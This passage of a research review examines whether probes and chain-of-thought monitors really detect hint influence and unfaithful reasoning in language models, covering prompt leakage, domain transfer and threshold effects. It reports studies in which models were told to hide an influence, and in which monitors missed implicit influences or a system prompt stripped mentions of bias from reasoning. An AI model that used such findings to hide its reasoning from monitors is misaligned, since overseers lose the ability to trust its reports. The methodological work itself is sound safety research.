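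The pattern reversed when the hint-induced data came from LogiQA's logic questions instead of maths questions. Llama's probes no longer transferred, while Qwen's reached 0.553 (p = 0.046). On the annotated logic questions alone, Qwen's probes reached 0.599 (p = 0.016), but that test had only 37 responses. The Qwen results were exploratory and were not corrected for the number of tests, so they could easily be due to chance.

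The case for hints over instructions therefore depends mostly on one comparison, 0.616 against 0.431 for Llama on incorrect answers. The two methods did equally well on correct answers, but that test was weak because it included only 26 unfaithful responses. Oddly, the hint-induced probe transferred to incorrect answers even though it was trained only on correct ones. Angdembay and colleagues don't identify what the two kinds of response have in common.

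The two constructed datasets are more alike than this contrast suggests. Llama probes trained on one and tested on the other averaged 0.61 to 0.63. In both datasets, the model had seen the correct answer before it wrote the positive examples, and probes trained on either one may be detecting this. The main direction separating the classes was also similar in the two datasets, but it didn't explain the transfer to human labels.

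A response can be unfaithful for reasons unrelated to a hint, so a probe could fail to match human judgements of faithfulness and still detect hints well. The results are stronger evidence against the claim that a probe trained on instructed rationalisation detects rationalisation in general.

### Explicit and implicit influence

An instruction in the prompt can also help monitors, because if the chain of thought repeats it, a monitor only has to notice the repetition. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, measured this effect by presenting the same irrelevant detail in two ways. The detail appears in passing in the implicit version, while in the explicit version the prompt tells the model to act on it and hide that it did.

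They tested seven reasoning models on four tasks. A monitor based on GPT-5 knew which detail to look for, but not whether the model's answer had changed. The table gives the share of changed answers or ratings in which it detected the influence:

| Task | Example of an implicit influence | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday choice between two options | A remark that one airline has faced criticism over labour practices | 62% | 16% |
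| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | The poet is vegan | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | The correct answers to the example questions are all in the same position | 60% | About 19% |
| Choosing a software library | Concern about how a project treats its contributors | 94% | 93% |

The 19% follows from the reported gap of 41 points. Grok 3 Mini accounts for much of the 19%, since the monitor caught 75% of that model's changed answers but averaged only 5% for the other six models.

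In the explicit version, the prompt told the models to conceal the influence, but they often revealed it by discussing that instruction. The monitor counted a chain of thought as showing influence if the reasoning treated the detail as a request to follow. The high detection rate in the explicit version therefore partly measures how often models repeat their instructions. Hints mentioned in passing don't have this effect because they come with no instruction to repeat.

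Some of the gap may also come from answers that changed by chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the models were right only 7% to 31% of the time without the pattern, so their answers may vary from run to run. If an answer changed by chance, the chain of thought contains no influence to detect. An explicit instruction probably causes a larger share of the changes, which would raise its detection rate even if the monitor recognised both kinds of influence equally well.

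Implicit influence was easier to detect when the model had to reason in order to use the detail. Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced some remarks about an option with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, such as facts linking an airline to a contractor that had withheld overtime pay. This raised detection on the everyday choices from 12% to 51%. A system prompt that told models to focus on practical factors, such as price and timing, reduced detection on the full set from 16% to 5% but barely reduced how often they switched. A developer might add such a prompt to reduce bias, but its main effect would be to remove mentions of the bias from the chain of thought.

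### When an instruction detector is useful

Detecting instructions can be a reasonable goal. A company might want to know when a customer's system prompt contains an instruction to deceive users, even if it is buried in a long document or worded so that a keyword search would miss it. The detector can then legitimately use information from the prompt, and it should be tested on new instructions and compared with a text classifier that reads the prompt. Natarajan and colleagues similarly advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

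A claim to detect deception or hint influence needs two further results:

- The AUROC between responses that followed the instruction and responses that didn't, with the same instruction in every prompt. An instruction detector scores about 0.50 here.
- The AUROC on positives that had no instruction, reported separately. An instruction detector should be near 0.50 here too.

The first control needs an adjustment for hints, because a model that refuses to argue for B usually gives a different final answer. Researchers can instead tell the model to argue for B on questions that it almost always answers with B anyway. A hint-influence detector should not flag these responses. For the second control, the positives can be responses in which a passing suggestion changed the answer, and the negatives can be responses to similar suggestions that had no effect.

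## Testing on new questions, hints and domains

If a detector relies on a cue that correlates with the label only in its training data, it should do worse on data without that correlation. Researchers therefore test detectors on new questions, hints or subjects, and often take a good score as evidence against leakage. But each of these tests removes the correlation for only some prompt cues, and a detector can still use the others.

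### What each test holds out

The table lists four tests, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| What is new in the test data | Cues it breaks | Cues that may still work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions from the same source | The identity of individual questions | Subject, difficulty, the model's own preference |
| A hint type, on the same pool of questions | The wording of the hint | Subject, difficulty, how tempting the hinted option is |
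| A subject area, with a similar hint | Links between subjects and labels | Difficulty, signs that the model is unsure |
| A kind of influence, such as reordering the options instead of stating an opinion | Whatever the training hints had in common, such as an appeal to authority | Difficulty, and also subject if the questions come from the same pool |

A new hint type ranks below a new subject area because it often removes a cue that was of little use to the classifier. If every training prompt contains the same hint, its wording can't separate positives from negatives, but the subject of the question often can.

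Difficulty remains in every row. A model that is unsure of an answer may be easy to sway by any method, on any subject.

### Results from the testbed

Ivanova and colleagues tested their detectors on a second domain for each hint task. For the user-opinion task, they switched from moral anecdotes to Reddit comments that the model had to classify as sarcastic or sincere. The user might add "My read on this is that it's sarcastic, but curious what you think." This test set has 4,633 responses to 98 comments. For the professor hint, they used 20 questions from PIQA, a set of practical questions such as how to remove permanent marker from wooden furniture.

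| Task | Detector | g-mean², original domain | g-mean², new domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User opinion | Linear probe | 0.809 | About chance |
| User opinion | Few-shot monitor (yes or no) | 0.825 | About chance |
| Professor hint | Zero-shot monitor | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Professor hint | TF-IDF | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Professor hint | Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Both tests change the subject but keep the hint much the same, so they belong in the third row of the earlier table. The falls are what one would expect if the detectors had learned which subjects go with which label. Ivanova and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the professor hint, where the textual markers of hint-following on moral dilemmas didn't carry over to physical reasoning.

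TF-IDF's performance dropped the least on the sarcasm task, and Ivanova and colleagues take this as a sign that some textual markers of sycophancy work in both domains. Those markers could instead be words that express hesitation. In their published example, the sycophantic chain of thought contains the phrase "a bit torn" and keeps introducing alternatives, while the unhinted one moves fairly steadily to its answer. An entropy-only baseline also did well on this task. A classifier that had learned words that express uncertainty would transfer to sarcasm, but it might only measure susceptibility to hints.

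The attention probe's improvement is too small to mean much with 20 questions. If 12 questions supply the positives and 8 the negatives, and a detector classifies all responses to a question the same way, a score of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.14, twice the improvement. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because a detector can classify responses to the same question differently.

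It is also unclear why 492 of the 1,196 PIQA responses are labeled independent of the hint. Ivanova and colleagues chose 20 questions on which the hint had a measurable effect, but under their label rules, independent responses come only from questions where the hint changes almost nothing. Either the hint had no real effect on some of the 20 questions, or the PIQA labels follow a different rule. If that rule allowed responses to the same question to have different labels, a detector could do well by checking whether the final answer matched the hint.

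The later conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, adds human reviewers and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. The reviewers often did no better than chance, as did monitors with optimised prompts. In the blog post, trained classifiers beat monitors on six of nine tasks, but in the conference version no type of method dominates. The conference version also combines all the methods into an ensemble, selected on the original domain and scored on the new one. This avoids the inflated score that would come from picking the best of many detectors after the new-domain test. The ensemble beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

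### A lost signal or a misplaced threshold

A probe's g-mean² can fall on new data because the signal is lost or because the threshold is misplaced. For each probe, Ivanova and colleagues tried 99 thresholds on validation data from the original domain, kept the best one and used it unchanged on the new domain. If every score is higher in the new domain, that threshold will flag nearly everything.

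The next table assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the original domain, positives score 2 points higher than negatives on average, and the threshold is halfway between them.

| Situation | g-mean², old threshold | AUROC | g-mean², best new threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original domain | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| New domain, all scores 1.65 higher | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
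| New domain, both classes centred on the old threshold | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| New domain, gap of 0.5 and negatives centred 0.5 above the old threshold | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The three new-domain cases look almost identical at the old threshold, but AUROC distinguishes them. The signal is intact in the first, gone in the second, and mostly gone in the third, where the threshold is also wrong.

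An ordinary g-mean² can't be higher than the AUROC, because the detector ranks a pair correctly whenever the positive is above the threshold and the negative is below it. A high g-mean² therefore guarantees a high AUROC, but the AUROC could be almost anything when g-mean² is low. The guarantee may not hold for the two hint tasks, because their g-mean² uses an adjusted true positive rate.

On the sarcasm task, AUROC fell less than g-mean², and Ivanova and colleagues attribute much of the fall to thresholds. The few-shot monitor that scored 0.825 outputs only yes or no, so it has no AUROC, but it may still be biased towards yes. Adding its true positive rate to its true negative rate would help distinguish bias from a failure to detect hint influence, since random guessing gives a total of 1 whatever the bias. For example, a monitor with rates of 0.99 and 0.26 has a g-mean² of only 0.26, but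 its total of 1.25 shows that it does better than guessing.

This bias is clear in the testbed's task of predicting when a model will stop thinking. When Ivanova and colleagues tuned the monitors' thresholds on chemistry questions and applied them to maths puzzles, the monitors flagged 93% of the test examples, although only half were positive. With that many flags, g-mean² can't exceed 0.14, even if a monitor ranks the examples perfectly.

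Thresholds are a less likely explanation for the professor hint. AUROC was significantly lower for this hint than for the sycophancy task, although g-mean² was higher, so poor ranking was probably a bigger part of the problem.

A stable AUROC in a new domain shows that the detector still has some signal, but that signal may come from the prompt. A detector that measures susceptibility to hints would give higher scores to most responses about everyday knowledge than to those about algebra, where Mirtaheri and Belkin found more resistance to hints. Prompt leakage could therefore make a threshold tuned on algebra too low for everyday knowledge, while AUROC within each domain stayed high.

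Ivanova and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained detectors to predict the entropy of the model's answer partway through its reasoning. The attention probe explained 42% of the variance in the original domain, but in the typical new domain it did worse than always guessing the average. Average entropy was 0.03 on reading-comprehension questions and 0.45 on logic puzzles. They suggest that the probe may still detect confidence but put it on the wrong scale.

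Researchers can measure how much a misplaced threshold lowers the score by choosing a new threshold with a few labelled questions from the new domain, separate from the test questions, and comparing the two scores. They should still report the score with the old threshold, because someone who uses the detector on an unfamiliar domain won't have labels to adjust the threshold.

### A prompt signal that transfers

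Predictions based on prompt information can work across subjects too. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only activations from the last token of the question. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe subtracts the average activation for questions the model gets wrong from the average for those it gets right, and scores new questions along the resulting direction.

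They trained the probes on general trivia and tested them on new kinds of question. For comparison, they trained classifiers on a separate model's representation of the question text, and also asked each model to state its confidence. A text classifier did slightly better than the probes on trivia. On new factual subjects, the probes beat the best alternative:

| Test questions | Advantage over the best alternative, in AUROC points |
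| --- | --- |
| Which country a city is in | 5 to 18 |
| Birth years of notable people | 10 to 22 |
| Olympic gold medals | 4 to 15 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifiers relied on links between wording and correctness that held only for trivia, while the probes detected the model's internal estimate of whether it would answer correctly. This signal suits their purpose, but in a hint detector it would count as leakage. Models are probably easier to sway on questions they would otherwise get wrong, so a hint detector could rely on this signal across subjects without detecting influence in any response.

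### Transfer between hint types

*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* cites transfer between hint types as evidence that its OLMo probes detect influence. The author trained a probe on each of the six hint types and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.845 when the training and test types matched and 0.745 when they differed. Most pairs scored between 0.8 and 0.9 among four of the types: the professor's opinion, the claimed earlier answer, the metadata tag and the grading system. Because these hints are worded differently, the author concludes that the probes can't be picking up surface features of the hint text, and that the model has a shared feature for persuasion by something like an authority.

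The result shows that the probes didn't depend on a particular phrase such as "Stanford professor", but such a phrase would have been little help in training anyway, because every prompt of a given type contains the same hint. The more serious worry is that the probes depend on the questions, and the transfer test barely addresses it. All six types use the same pool of questions, divided the same way into training and test questions. Young, whose data the author used, also pointed all six hints for a question at the same wrong answer. If a question is hard and that wrong answer is tempting, several of the hints are likely to work.

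Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy. The professor hint changes the answer on 80% of the hard questions and 30% of the easy ones, and the metadata tag changes it on 75% and 25%. A probe that learned only to recognise hard questions would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on both hints, so its performance would transfer fully from one to the other even though it doesn't detect influence.

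Classifiers can also use the match between the final answer and the hinted option as a cue on new types of hint, because it works the same way whether the hint comes from a professor or a tag.

Reliance on the final answer could also explain the worst failures. A probe trained on the hint that moves the suggested option to first place scored between 0.28 and 0.65 on the other hint types. The author says this is because reordering the options doesn't involve persuasion. But the hinted option in that training data is always A, so the probe could have learned to detect the answer A, which helps little when the hint can point to any letter. If the influence rate in the training data was close to the 11.4% in the test data, the probe also had only about 18 influenced responses to learn from.

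A probe trained on the hint about unauthorised access to the answer key scored 0.873 on the professor hint, but a probe trained on the professor hint scored only 0.684 on the answer-key hint. The author suggests that the answer-key hint triggers additional safety-related processing. The asymmetry could be due to chance, however, because the second test had only 44 responses, of which about 36 were influenced and 8 were not. The 95% interval around 0.684 runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.87.

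The author could test the susceptibility explanation with activations already saved from the end of the prompt. If probes trained on these activations transfer between hint types about as well as probes trained on later ones, the shared signal exists before any reasoning. If they transfer much worse, difficulty alone is a poorer explanation, although the match between answer and hint would remain a possible one.

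### New hints on new questions

A more decisive test would change the hint and the questions together:

1. Train the detector on one hint and one subject, such as a professor's opinion on science questions.
2. Test it on a different hint and subject, such as a metadata tag on everyday-knowledge questions.
3. Match the two sets by switch rate, so that both contain the same proportion of questions at each level.
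4. Train a prompt-only baseline on the same training data and test it on the same new data.

Matching matters because hint strength affects how easy the positives are to detect and how many of their labels are right. In the testbed's original professor-hint test set, 52 of the 64 hint-following questions were in the stronger group, where the model gave the hinted answer at least 82% of the time. In the user-opinion test set, only 5 of 32 positive anecdotes were in the stronger group, even with a lower cut-off of 65%. A detector could appear to transfer well just because the new hint had a stronger effect, or badly because it had a weaker one.

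This matching makes the training and test sets comparable, but a detector can still use difficulty as a cue within the test set. A researcher can match the two classes on unhinted entropy, but not on switch rate, because switch rate determines the label. Matching on entropy also guards against detectors that infer difficulty from hesitation in the response, a shortcut that a prompt-only baseline might miss.

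If the detector reaches 0.80 on the new data and the baseline falls to 0.50, leakage is an unlikely explanation for the detector's score. If both reach 0.75, the test is inconclusive. Angdembay and colleagues included such a baseline when they tested Llama's hint-induced probe on human labels, and the baseline's low score is largely why their modest result is informative.

### When a detector doesn't transfer

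A failure to transfer doesn't prove leakage, because influence may look different in the new domain. A model that gives in to a user on a moral dilemma may change how much weight it puts on loyalty or honesty, while on a sarcasm question it may change how it interprets the tone of a comment. A TF-IDF classifier could learn words that are real signs of influence in the moral reasoning and find none of them in the sarcasm reasoning. A linear probe could also fail to transfer if the model represents influence along a different direction in each domain.

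The correctness probes transferred to several factual subjects and to simple sums, but they were close to chance on GSM8K's word problems, however much trivia they were trained on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the model may represent factual and arithmetic correctness along different directions. Since the probes worked on simple sums, their failure on GSM8K may have more to do with multi-step reasoning than with arithmetic. Neither explanation implies that their success on factual questions was an artefact.

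Narrow training data can also make a detector fail. Ivanova and colleagues trained detectors to predict when Qwen3-32B would stop thinking and when Gemma would delete itself. They kept the same test set of maths and logic puzzles but varied the training data. Some detectors did better after training on a mixture of chemistry, moral dilemmas, reading comprehension and other reasoning tasks than after training on puzzles like those in the test. They credit the mixture's diversity, though for self-deletion it was also much larger, with 772 prompts compared with 31 puzzles. A hint detector trained only on moral dilemmas might likewise fail on sarcasm because its training data had too few kinds of example.

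If a detector fails in a new domain, training a new detector there can help explain why. If the new detector clearly beats a prompt-only baseline, the responses probably contain information that the original detector didn't learn to use. If it can't, the domain may be a poor place to test any hint detector. Leakage becomes a more plausible explanation for the original detector's earlier success if the original prompt-only baseline also did well in the old domain and its performance drops by about as much in the new one.
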